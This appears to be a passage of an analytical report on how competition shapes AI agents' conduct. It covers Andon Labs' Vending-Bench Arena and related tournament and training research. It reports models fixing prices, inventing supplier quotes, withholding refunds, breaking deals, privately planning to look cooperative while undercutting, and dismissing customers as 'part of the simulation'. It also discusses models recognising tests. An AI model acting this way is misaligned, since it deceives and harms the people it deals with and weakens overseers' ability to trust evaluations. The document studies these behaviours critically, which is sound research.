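OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicized the April result as a win for clean tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). GPT-5.5 took part in price cartels, but its tactics were cleaner than Opus 4.7's. It cited real prices to suppliers, while Opus 4.7 invented quotes. Both models received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items, and GPT-5.5 paid them all while Opus 4.7 paid none.

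A few hundred refunds at $2 or $3 each would total perhaps $500 to $1,000. Refusing to pay them probably raised Opus 4.7's balance, unless unhappy customers stay away afterward, but the model still lost. A dishonest act can raise an agent's score by too little to change its rank.

#### Opus 4.8: fewer lies and worse business decisions

In May, Andon Labs found none of the deception or power-seeking in Opus 4.8 that it had seen in other recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than those models. In one run it agreed to coordinate, raised its core drink prices by about 34%, and later noted that the collusion had "held perfectly." It also warned a rival that it and its partner had much deeper reserves for a price war.

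Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in both versions, though its better conduct was not obviously the reason. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. In one run it lost over $9,000 to a "membership" scheme, more than its best average balance for a whole year ($5,787). It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena it priced a Coke well above its competitors' and refused to cut the price even when sales stopped, which it called "premium positioning."

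Opus 4.8 also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. At the maximum reasoning setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7. When an agent's working text gets too long, the software condenses it and some details are lost. This happened more than twice as often to Opus 4.8, which may be why it did better with less reasoning. A post that Backlist reproduces lists weak resistance to adversarial agents among Opus 4.8's problems.

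Bargaining with suppliers can raise profit as much as joining a cartel. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. If a drink costs $1.50 and sells for $2.15, the profit is 65 cents. A cartel that raises the price by 34%, to $2.88, increases the profit to $1.38. An agent that instead buys the drink for 75 cents and still sells it for $2.15 makes $1.40.

#### Fable 5: the cartel organizer that came last

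Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model that proposed price-fixing in the five June runs. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did, although it had taken part in cartels in April. Fable 5 finished behind both models.

Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, but even after allowing for that, its rate of collusion was more than double. In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would appear about 10% of the time, so this result is only suggestive.

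The strength of the Arena finding depends on the number of cartels. If there were five, and all three models were equally likely to start each one, the same model would start all five about 1% of the time. With two cartels, the same model would start both one time in three.

Counting agreements can also miss collusion. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes a case where Fable 5 refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices.

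Refusing to join a cartel may have helped GPT-5.5, since an outsider can undercut the cartel's prices. But this can't explain why Fable 5 finished behind Opus 4.8, which accepted its invitations. Fable 5 may have been a slightly weaker manager. In the single-agent version, its best average balance was $5,680, a little below Opus 4.8's, and it trailed Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting.

### The July round

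The three entrants in the July round, which seems to be the most recent, were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Each knew its rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

All three agents were paying $1.50 for a drink when Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, promising that everyone would sell out at a profit within a couple of days. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

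An agent can take the whole market by undercutting its rivals by one cent. At $2.15, each drink makes a profit of 65 cents. If the three agents share the customers equally, each makes about 22 cents per drink sold at the location. If Sol charges $2.14 and takes every customer, it makes 64 cents per drink, almost three times as much, and the others make nothing. Once the others match the cut, the three are level again, and each drink makes one cent less than before. The lead Sol gains before its rivals react still counts fully toward its rank.

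According to TechFeed, Opus 5 then accused Sol of manipulation but didn't report it. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol asked management to penalize Opus 5. Opus 5 then proposed that each agent sell different products. It later rejected another price floor because it judged that this might violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, although its own proposal to divide the market could have violated the same law.

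Opus 5 also offered a truce in the price war while planning in its private reasoning to look cooperative and keep undercutting on the most profitable products. It dropped a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't tell Kimi K3 for a week, while both rivals were undercutting it. Without being told to, it started a wholesale business and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail pricing. It lied to suppliers about having better offers. Unlike Opus 4.6, it didn't falsely promise refunds, but it ignored complaints that deserved them.

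Andon Labs counted 11 agreements broken by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. These totals don't account for how many agreements each agent made. An agent that keeps offering truces has more to break, just as Fable 5's many emails gave it more chances to propose a cartel.

In the three-way contest, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Press reports often give Opus 5 a higher figure, $11,182, which is its average over five runs of the single-agent version. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes the three-way contest and then reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, at $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) credits Opus 5 with setting a record while breaking truces, but the model set that record in the single-agent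 version, where it had no rivals.

This mix-up makes the runner-up look like a runaway winner, and breaking deals look like the way to win.

### Does misconduct go with rank?

The four rounds from April to July allow seven comparisons between two entrants whose conduct differed. The better-behaved one finished ahead in four: GPT-5.5 against Opus 4.7, both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 against Fable 5, and Sol against Opus 5. The worse-behaved one finished ahead in three: Opus 4.7 against Opus 4.8, and both Sol and Opus 5 against Kimi K3. This split is about what chance would produce. The difference in conduct between Sol and Kimi K3 is also very small, since Sol broke two deals and Kimi K3 broke one. Several models appear more than once, so the seven comparisons provide less evidence than seven independent ones would.

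Which conduct spreads also depends on what people do with the standings. The three July entrants broke an average of 4.7 agreements each. Suppose that copies of a model break as many agreements as the original did:

| Use of the July standings | Average agreements broken afterward |
|---|---|
| Copy only the winner | 2.0 |
| Make copies in proportion to final balance | 5.4 |
| Keep the top two and drop the last | 6.5 |

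A company that adopts only the winner, Sol, gets the agent that broke two agreements. Under the Arena's instructions, the most profitable agents continue and the others are shut down, which could easily favor breaking deals. If two of the three agents continue, Opus 5 is one of them. The top two could also have swapped places, since Opus 5 would have needed only about 6% more money to catch Sol.

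Even a clear correlation could come from competence, because differences in how well the models bargain, restock and spot fraud can be worth thousands of dollars. Opus 4.8 also faced a partly different set of opponents in May, when it finished behind two rivals, than in June, when it finished ahead of Fable 5.

Andon Labs could separate the effects of conduct and competence by running one model many times against the same rivals, with an instruction to deal honestly in half of the runs. Five runs of each version would probably not be enough. If the final balance varies between runs with a standard deviation of 25% of its average, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard deviation of about 16%, so only a gap of around 30% or more would be distinguishable from chance. To detect a gap of 10%, Andon Labs would need about 50 runs of each version, which would be expensive at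 up to 100 million tokens per agent in every run.

Without such a test, the best guess is that the effect depends on the kind of misconduct. Withholding refunds and keeping unbilled goods save money directly, and if a supplier believes an invented quote, the agent pays less for its stock. A cartel is less certain to help because it is easy to undercut. Breaking a deal brings a quick gain but gives rivals a reason to cut prices or refuse the next offer, and this retaliation is the main drawback because management never steps in.

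### What if the agents know it's a simulation?

Several of these models recognized that they were in a simulation, and some used this as an excuse. Andon Labs quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment to a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway." In one run, Fable 5 first ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation," but later considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability."

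People who bluff at poker or betray allies in the board game Diplomacy aren't necessarily dishonest outside the game. The agents' case is different because everyone at a poker table has agreed to a game that includes bluffing, while nothing in the Arena's instructions covers lying. The agents were threatened with shutdown and told to beat their rivals, which perhaps excuses some of what they did, but a real employer might also tell an agent to do whatever it takes, and would probably not mean fraud.

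Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, argues that a model that misbehaves only when it thinks it's in a simulation isn't necessarily safe. According to TechFeed, he reasons that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell tests from real work.

Some measurements support him. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether the model underlying Fable 5 could tell records of real AI work from synthetic reproductions of them. According to Anthropic, the model got 84% of the paired comparisons right, compared with 78% for Opus 4.8, 60% for Opus 4.7 and 50% for guessing. A vending business with $500 and a cast of invented suppliers is probably easier to recognize as synthetic than those reproductions were. The serious mistake would be for an agent running a real business to decide that its customers aren't real.

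Awareness of the simulation also can't fully explain Fable 5's conduct. The model lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. If it had believed that nothing in the simulation counted, it should have been willing to commit the fraud too. Andon Labs suggests that the model may avoid what is easy to detect rather than what does the most harm, since soft lies and price coordination are harder to flag than fraud. The company calls this speculative, and a single refusal is too little evidence to rule out other explanations. For example, training may have given the model clearer examples of insurance fraud than of price-fixing.

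Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, cited ethics and integrity when it refused to collude. When Opus 4.8 refused, it seemed to Andon Labs to be worried about consequences. If those were the real reasons, Opus 4.8 should behave less well when it thinks nobody will act on a complaint. Andon Labs could test this by telling some agents that management investigates every complaint and others that it ignores them all.

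Anthropic and Andon Labs came to different conclusions about Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) finds "no new concerning alignment properties," and the company also reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Andon Labs' account of the Arena, which describes 11 broken agreements, came out within a week. Both could be right, because Anthropic's figures come from standard audits, while the Arena combines a profit goal, rivals and weak oversight over thousands of messages. Andon Labs sells evaluations to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in finding what standard audits miss. But Anthropic had already described its own testing of long contests between agents as "still limited" in its card for Mythos Preview, where it called Andon Labs' assessment a valuable source of evidence.

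## How the mix of opponents decides who wins

Claude Opus 4.8 moved up from last place in Vending-Bench Arena between May and June 2026, when one of its two rivals changed. In most contests, an entrant's score depends on which opponents it faces, so finishing first shows only that it did best against that particular field. The winner can change even when the opponents are the same but their proportions differ.

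Researchers have studied this effect longest in a game simple enough to work out by hand.

### Tit for tat and its field

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. In the iterated version, the same players play many rounds, so each can respond to the other's earlier choices.

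Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. His first tournament had 14 entries and his second had 63. Every program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and Axelrod ranked them by average points. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won both times. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

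Tit for tat can't outscore its opponent in a match. It answers each defection by defecting in the next round, so it never defects more often than its opponent. Their scores end up equal unless the opponent defects in the last round, in which case tit for tat has no chance to answer and finishes 5 points behind. It can still win a tournament because it earns a lot from opponents willing to cooperate and loses little to the rest.

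Whether that is enough depends on the mix of opponents. Suppose five tit-for-tat programs enter a tournament with one program that always defects and a few that always cooperate. Each program plays every other program once, for 200 rounds.

| Program | Total with three cooperators | Total with four cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 4,399 | 4,999 |
| Always cooperate | 4,200 | 4,800 |
| Always defect | 4,020 | 5,020 |

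The defector wins all its matches in both fields. It gets 204 points from each match with tit for tat and 1,000 from each match with a cooperator. One extra cooperator moves it from last place to first.

The field in Axelrod's second tournament favored tit for tat. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the tournament from the surviving code in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Entrants had known that tit for tat won the first tournament, and many designed programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. On average, the programs cooperated 75% of the time. Even so, tit for tat won only 63% of 25,000 reruns. A similar but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which can also break out of mutual retaliation, won 31%. Axelrod reported one run, so different random numbers could easily have produced a different winner.

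Adding a few newcomers usually would not have changed the winner. Knight and colleagues added every possible set of four from 209 other strategies, and tit for tat still won 75% of the resulting 77 million tournaments. (They averaged each pairing over many repeats, which removes most of the luck, so this figure isn't comparable with the 63%.) But when they added all 209 at once, tit for tat dropped out of the top 16, and the best of the original entries was Borufsen's program, in 16th place.

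Mistakes also hurt tit for tat. If one of two tit-for-tat programs defects by mistake, they take turns retaliating and average 2.5 points per round instead of 3. Another mistake can lock them into mutual defection. In a long enough match with random errors, their average falls to 2.25, the same as if both had moved at random. With errors in 1% of moves, Borufsen's program came tenth in the original field and tit for tat finished behind it. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that this test is a little unfair, because the programmers might have prepared for errors if the rules had mentioned them.

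In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that performs well across diverse settings.

### Winning nearly every match and finishing 200th

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies with the opposite strength to tit for tat's. An extortion strategy looks only at the previous round, and cooperates with a probability that depends on what both players did in it. With the right four probabilities, it forces a fixed relation between the two average scores, whatever the opponent does:

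own score − 1 = χ × (opponent's score − 1)

The 1 is the payoff each player gets when both defect, and χ is the extortion factor, which is greater than 1. When χ is 2, the extortioner earns 2 points above that payoff for every point the opponent earns above it.

The strategy called Extort-2 uses these probabilities of cooperating:

- 8/9 if both players cooperated in the previous round
- 1/2 if only the opponent defected
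- 1/3 if only Extort-2 defected
- 0 if both defected

Against a program that always cooperates, Extort-2 switches to defecting after one in nine of its cooperative rounds and switches back after one in three of its defecting rounds, so it cooperates in three-quarters of the rounds. Its average score is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.5, while the opponent gets 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. Those scores are 2.5 and 1.25 above the minimum, as the formula requires.

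The opponent can't improve its score by fighting back, because anything that lowers the extortioner's score lowers its own too. Its best reply is to cooperate every time, even when the extortion factor is 3. In that case, it gets 1.91 points and the extortioner gets 3.73. Press and Dyson concluded that an opponent that adjusts its play to raise its own score will eventually give in.

Two copies of Extort-2 can each earn twice as much above the minimum as the other only if both earn exactly the minimum, 1 point per round. Neither copy cooperates after a round in which both defected, so the first such round ends cooperation for good. A long match between Extort-2 and tit for tat has the same result, because tit for tat forces equal scores.

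Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, ran a tournament of 204 strategies that shows how little winning matches can matter:

| Strategy | Matches won | Points per round | Rank by points |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp (trained by computer) | 23% | 2.94 | 1 |
| Tit for tat | 0% | 2.64 | 69 |
| Extort-2 | 85% | 1.82 | 200 |
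| Always defect | 93% | 1.81 | 203 |

Both players defected in 65% of Extort-2's rounds. Ranking these four by matches won would nearly reverse their order.

Extortion does even worse if players copy successful strategies, because extortioners meet each other more often as they spread. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, simulated populations in which players imitate those with higher payoffs. With the payoffs they used, selection favored extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer. In a group that small, hurting an opponent noticeably improves a player's relative position, as it does for the spiteful firm that floods its own market. In larger populations, generosity does better. According to *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013), most generous strategies can readily replace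 strategies that aren't generous.

Extortion lasts in one setting, where the extortioners come from a separate population and never have to play each other. Hilbe and colleagues modeled hosts and the organisms living inside them, with the hosts adapting more slowly. The hosts evolved to extort, and on average they received more than 90% of the gains. A tournament entrant that never changes its play might have a similar advantage over rivals that keep learning, provided nobody enters a copy of it.

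Extortioners could also avoid the problem by recognizing and cooperating with each other. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) calculated that a related strategy, which holds every opponent to 2 points per round, loses out to a population that always defects. If it can recognize copies of itself and cooperate with them, however, it takes over once it makes up more than 20% of the population. They expect this advantage to last only until opponents learn to counter or imitate the signal that copies use to recognize each other.

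In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) found that this kind of recognition emerged in strategies evolved by computer, without anyone deliberately programming it. One group at the 2004 prisoner's dilemma competition did program it deliberately.

### The Southampton team

The competition marked the 20th anniversary of Axelrod's work and allowed people to submit more than one program. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007), the University of Southampton group's own account, says the group submitted four teams of 28 programs. Those 112 programs made up just over half of the 223 entries. *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grossman, 2004) gave the number as 60, but an account by rival entrants also gives 112. Southampton took the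 top three places.

The programs could communicate only through their moves, so each one began every match with a fixed sequence of cooperations and defections that served as a password. If the opponent's opening moves matched the leader's password, an ordinary team member cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points per round and the member none. Ordinary members cooperated with each other and always defected against programs outside the team. The leader played tit for tat against outside programs.

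We can see what the sacrifice achieves in a hypothetical tournament with one leader, two helpers and ten outsiders that play tit for tat. Each player faces every other player for 200 rounds, and we can ignore the few points lost to the passwords.

| Program | Total if all 13 play tit for tat | Total with the team |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 7,200 | 8,000 |
| Each helper | 7,200 | 2,640 |
| Each outsider | 7,200 | 6,398 |

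The helpers together give up 9,120 points to add 800 to the leader's total. They also defect against every outsider, which lowers each outsider's score by 802 points and accounts for half of the leader's winning margin. This would be a terrible strategy for a team trying to maximize its combined score, but the prize went to the best single program.

The helpers also affected the ranking below Southampton's three leaders. In the contest without errors, those leaders scored 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511, according to Slany and Kienreich's *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. GRIM, a standard program that cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever, came fourth with 100,611. That strategy is usually too harsh, but around half of this field defected against every outsider, so a program that stopped cooperating with them at once lost the fewest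 points. Slany and Kienreich's own program, a forgiving version of tit for tat, finished 7 points behind GRIM because it kept trying to restore cooperation. They point out that GRIM had also played slightly more games. In the tournament of 272 strategies that Knight and colleagues ran, where far fewer opponents defected all the time, the forgiving program came third.

Slany and Kienreich had also brought a team of more than 10,000 members, but the organizers admitted only a few of them. By their calculation, another 100 helpers would have given their leader 196,291 points, 43% more than Southampton's best. They had an interest in saying so, but the arithmetic is simple, since each helper gives its leader 1,000 points in a 200-round match. Between two such teams, the number of entries matters more than the quality of the programs. Added copies of a model can distort a leaderboard in a similar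 way.

The organizers of the 2005 competition limited each institution to 20 entries in the open contests. Teams still took three of the top four places in the contest without errors, and Southampton again won the one with errors. Another contest allowed only one program per team, but collusion is hard to rule out even then. Slany and Kienreich had already entered programs under an invented name, apparently without the organizers noticing. They also suspected that the winner of the one-program contest had secret helpers, but later decided that it most likely had none.

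In *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance*, Au (2006) checked how far the 2005 results depended on any single team by removing each participant's programs in turn and recalculating everyone's average score.

### A strategy that works only while it is rare

Unlike the Southampton leaders, whose own team entered the opponents that favored them, a trading program that won a 1990 tournament at the Santa Fe Institute benefited from opponents that other people had entered. It would have lost that advantage if many people had copied it.

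The contest used a double auction, in which buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices at the same time. The Santa Fe Institute's *Double Auction Tournament* (1989), the guide for entrants, notes that the New York Stock Exchange works this way. In each step, traders first posted offers, and then only the holders of the highest bid and the lowest ask could trade. Each program was given the value of the goods to itself but not to others, so every offer revealed some information.

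The economist Todd Kaplan's winning program stayed silent while the others bargained, then took the deal when the highest bid and lowest ask were close together and the price was profitable. It relied on other traders to find the price. If everyone waits, nobody posts an offer and there is no price to take. When the organizers let successful programs multiply in later simulations, Kaplan's program spread and then did badly as it became common.

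In an invented example, each deal creates 40 points of gain. Two active bargainers split it equally, a waiter takes 30 from a deal with an active bargainer and leaves 10, and two waiters never trade. In a field without waiters, everyone averages 20, and a single waiter who joined would earn 30. If people keep copying whichever type earns more, the share of waiters rises to half. Both types then average 15, so waiting no longer has an advantage and everyone earns less than they would in a field without waiters.

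### Preying on weak players

In poker, the same results can produce different winners depending on whether the organizer counts winnings against the weakest players. The Annual Computer Poker Competition ranked programs in two-player poker in two ways. The total bankroll format added up each program's winnings against all opponents. The instant run-off format removed the program with the lowest total, recalculated the totals without its matches, and repeated this until one program was left.

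Suppose a careful program wins 10 chips from an aggressive program and 30 from a weak one, while the aggressive program wins 100 from the weak one.

| Program | Total bankroll | After removing the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | +40 | +10 |
| Aggressive | +90 | −10 |
| Weak | −130 | Out |

The aggressive program wins on total bankroll, even though it loses to the careful one. The run-off removes the program that lost 100 chips to it, so those chips no longer count.

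In two-player poker, there is in theory a way to play that no opponent can beat on average. Programs that come close to this are hard to beat in a run-off, but they don't win as much as they could from bad players, because exploiting a bad player's habits usually means taking risks that a good player could punish. The University of Alberta entered different programs in the two formats.

Eliminating the weakest entrants doesn't always help the most solid one. Rogers and colleagues tested elimination on a Southampton-style team of five among 18 rivals, with errors in 10% of moves. A team member won 96% of ordinary tournaments and 100% of those that repeatedly dropped the program with the lowest total so far. Errors make it hard for most programs to keep cooperating, but the team's helpers cooperate with each other without checking every move, so they scored well and outlasted the programs outside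 the team. Helpers therefore made up a growing share of the leader's opponents. Dropping the lowest scorer of only the latest round, which depends more on luck, cut the team's wins to 55%. Other researchers found elimination moderately effective against teams in tournaments without errors, where helpers score badly.

Language models' poker results also depend heavily on who else is at the table. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models play no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players can bet all their chips at any time. Each model first played 30 sessions of 100 hands against five copies of itself, then 30 more sessions of the same length against the other five models.

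| Model | Hands won against copies | Hands won in mixed play | Average win against copies | Average win in mixed play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.17% | 30.77% | 413 chips | 130 chips |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.80% | 19.20% | 205 | 168 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 17.23% | 18.67% | 165 | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.90% | 12.90% | 62 | 125 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 17.00% | 12.13% | 25 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.70% | 8.13% | 28 | 163 |

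When six copies of the same model play at a table, each has to win about a sixth of the hands, so only the mixed table can show which models do better. GPT-5.4 was the most aggressive. Against copies of itself, it voluntarily put chips into about 45% of hands, compared with roughly 18% to 23% for Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. The other copies often stayed in too, so the pots were large. At the mixed table, the cautious models folded more often, so GPT-5.4 won many more hands but far fewer chips in each.

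The opponents affected how the models played as well as their results. In mixed play, GPT-5.4 entered and raised significantly more hands, while Gemini, the most cautious model, entered and raised fewer. The other four didn't change significantly.

Winning the most hands doesn't necessarily mean making the most money. Multiplying the share of hands won by the average win gives GPT-5.4 about 71 chips per hand against copies of itself and about 40 in mixed play. The 71 chips weren't profit, since whatever one copy won, another lost. The 40 chips were the highest figure at the mixed table, ahead of Claude's 32, but they leave out the hands GPT-5.4 didn't win, and an aggressive player loses chips in many of those. Rong and colleagues measured winnings only on winning hands, and they say they didn't use these measures to rank the models by skill.

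### Choosing opponents for training

If an agent learns by playing, its opponents also determine what it becomes good at. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies against more than 170 known opponents, and all the trained strategies then won standard tournaments against that collection. Trained strategies also took 11 of the top 16 places in a field of 272 strategies. Most of that field came from the same software library as the training opponents, so the result doesn't show how the trained strategies would do against unfamiliar ones.

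In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, and it can forget how to beat a strategy that its copies no longer use. This matters most in games where strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that has moved from rock to paper to scissors may be no better than when it started, even though each new version beat the previous one.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top human league in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, is the classic attempt to solve this problem by designing the field of opponents. DeepMind trained a league of agents with different jobs. Three main agents, one for each of the game's factions, had to do well against everybody. They played against themselves and against saved earlier versions of agents in the league, with harder opponents coming up more often. One of the weightings used to choose opponents squared the agent's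 chance of losing, so an opponent it beat half the time came up 25 times as often as one it beat 90% of the time.

Some agents, called main exploiters, trained only to beat the current main agents. They could use a strange opening that any other opponent would have crushed, as long as it exposed a weakness in the main agents. League exploiters looked for strategies that the whole league handled badly. DeepMind regularly reset the exploiters to make them look for new weaknesses, and kept saved copies in the league so that the main agents wouldn't forget how to guard against the old ones.

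An exploiter might win a small tournament full of main agents and then lose to ordinary players. It was useful because it changed the mix of opponents the main agents faced, and their best response was to become harder to exploit. The resulting agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players. However, the league covered only the weaknesses its exploiters happened to find, and it needed far more computing power than plain self-play with one agent.

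### Playing with strangers

AlphaStar played a game in which one side could win only if the other lost. In games where players can gain by cooperating, an agent also has to work with partners it didn't train with, and skill with familiar partners may not carry over, as Calvano and colleagues found with their pricing programs.

Google DeepMind's Melting Pot tests how agents perform among different mixes of other agents, in simple video games where they share resources, trade or face problems like the prisoner's dilemma. A developer trains a group of agents in a game, and the evaluators then place some of them among unfamiliar background agents. The score is the average reward of the developer's agents alone. These agents are the majority in some tests and a small minority in others, so a group that does well only when it can set the conventions will score worse when it is the minority.

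More than 100 teams took part in a Melting Pot contest in 2023, and several of their entries did better than the organizers' standard agents. The 2024 Concordia contest applied the same idea to LLM agents in simulated social situations written in ordinary language. The agents had to haggle over prices, for instance, or decide whether to join a collective action that would work only if enough others joined. They had particular trouble when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm, though today's models may well do better.

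Pairing agents with unfamiliar partners makes it harder to win with a password or a habit that only copies share, but the organizer still chooses those partners. If most of them forgive every betrayal, a selfish agent will do well, as the defector did once it had four cooperators to exploit. Li, Hingston and Kendall, in *Engineering design of strategies for winning iterated prisoner's dilemma competitions*, suggest judging strategies on their results across many randomly chosen fields. Eight language models can form 56 three-way contests, and running all of them would show whether a model wins only when one particular opponent it can exploit is present.

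## What happens to honesty and quality when they are not scored

A ranking by sales, votes or wins doesn't count accuracy or care, and both can lower an agent's score. An agent that checks its claims has less time to improve its pitch, and a true description may sound duller than an invented one. An agent that skips the checks or invents details may outrank an equally able rival that doesn't.

Competition can have this effect through the prompt or through training. An instruction to win or be eliminated changes what a model writes but not its parameters, so deleting the instruction should undo the effect. Training on wins does change the parameters, so the model's new habits may persist in tasks that involve no competition.

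### Debating under a threat of elimination

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma et al., 2025) tested the effect of a competitive prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 worked on a shared task over several rounds, and each model could read everyone's earlier proposals. The competitive prompt described a zero-sum game with one winner, in which the loser "will receive no benefits and will be removed from the platform." It also defined completing the task as the agents' first priority. In the control, the same models debated without the contest.

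Another language model scored the answers for puffery (grand claims that nobody can check), incendiary tone and aggression toward other debaters. The table shows average scores for the ordinary debate, then the competitive one.

| Task | Puffery | Incendiary tone | Aggression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard search questions | 0.11 → 0.44 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.08 → 0.31 |
| Research proposals | 0.74 → 2.62 | 0.00 → 0.28 | 0.06 → 1.59 |
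| Persuasive essays | 0.50 → 1.80 | 0.24 → 1.62 | 0.14 → 1.17 |

The scores rose most on the two tasks without a correct answer. On the search questions, accuracy fell from 24% to 20%, but distinguishing a drop of that size from chance would take roughly 800 independent answers in each version.

The evidence on truthfulness is stronger. Ma and colleagues split the proposals and essays into separate claims, searched the web for evidence and rated each claim from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The average fell from 0.28 to 0.10 for research proposals and from 0.50 to 0.26 for essays. The puffery may explain some of this drop, since a web search is unlikely to find support for a boast.

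A neutral judge who commented on the proposals after each round made the debates calmer. On the essays, the judge's comments lowered the average score across all measured behaviors from 1.18 to 0.71 and raised the truthfulness rating from 0.26 to 0.36. But accuracy on the search questions fell further, to 10%.

The bad behavior probably didn't help anyone win. In another version of the experiment, the agents voted out the worst proposal in each round. On the essays, o3 won 57% of these debates, Gemini 31%, Grok 8% and Claude 4%. Gemini and Grok, the biggest boasters in the main experiment, therefore came second and third, and Claude, the most incendiary, came last. But the voters were rivals trying to survive, so their votes may not reflect what would persuade an outside audience.

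### Training on what an audience prefers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. El and Zou told them to write persuasively while staying true to the source. GPT-4o-mini played twenty judges with different personas, who each read two competing messages and chose one. These judges saw only the messages, so they couldn't check them against the product description, biography or article.

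El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, with two methods. In rejection fine-tuning, a model writes two messages about the same item and learns to imitate the one that most of the audience prefers, including the reasoning that led to it. The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict each audience member's comments.

Imitating winners can spread a habit that helps only slightly. Suppose a share m of messages contains an invented fact, and such a message beats an honest one with probability w. The share among the winning messages is then:

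m² + 2m(1 − m)w

If 1% of messages contain an invention and those messages beat honest ones 60% of the time, about 1.2% of winning messages will contain one. That is a relative increase of 20%, but only 0.2 percentage points.

The paper's best-known figures need the same care because they express gains and misconduct on different scales. Its abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split with the untrained model, so 6.3% means the trained model won 56.3% of comparisons. The increases in misconduct are relative changes from low starting rates.

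The sales and election pairs also combine figures from different training runs, while the social media figures come from a single run. The sales gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% increase comes from Llama with text feedback. In the election pair, the gain comes from Llama and the disinformation figure from Qwen.

The next table shows each run's results together for the text feedback method. "Flagged" means misrepresentation in sales and disinformation in the other two markets.

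| Market and model | Win rate against untrained model | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

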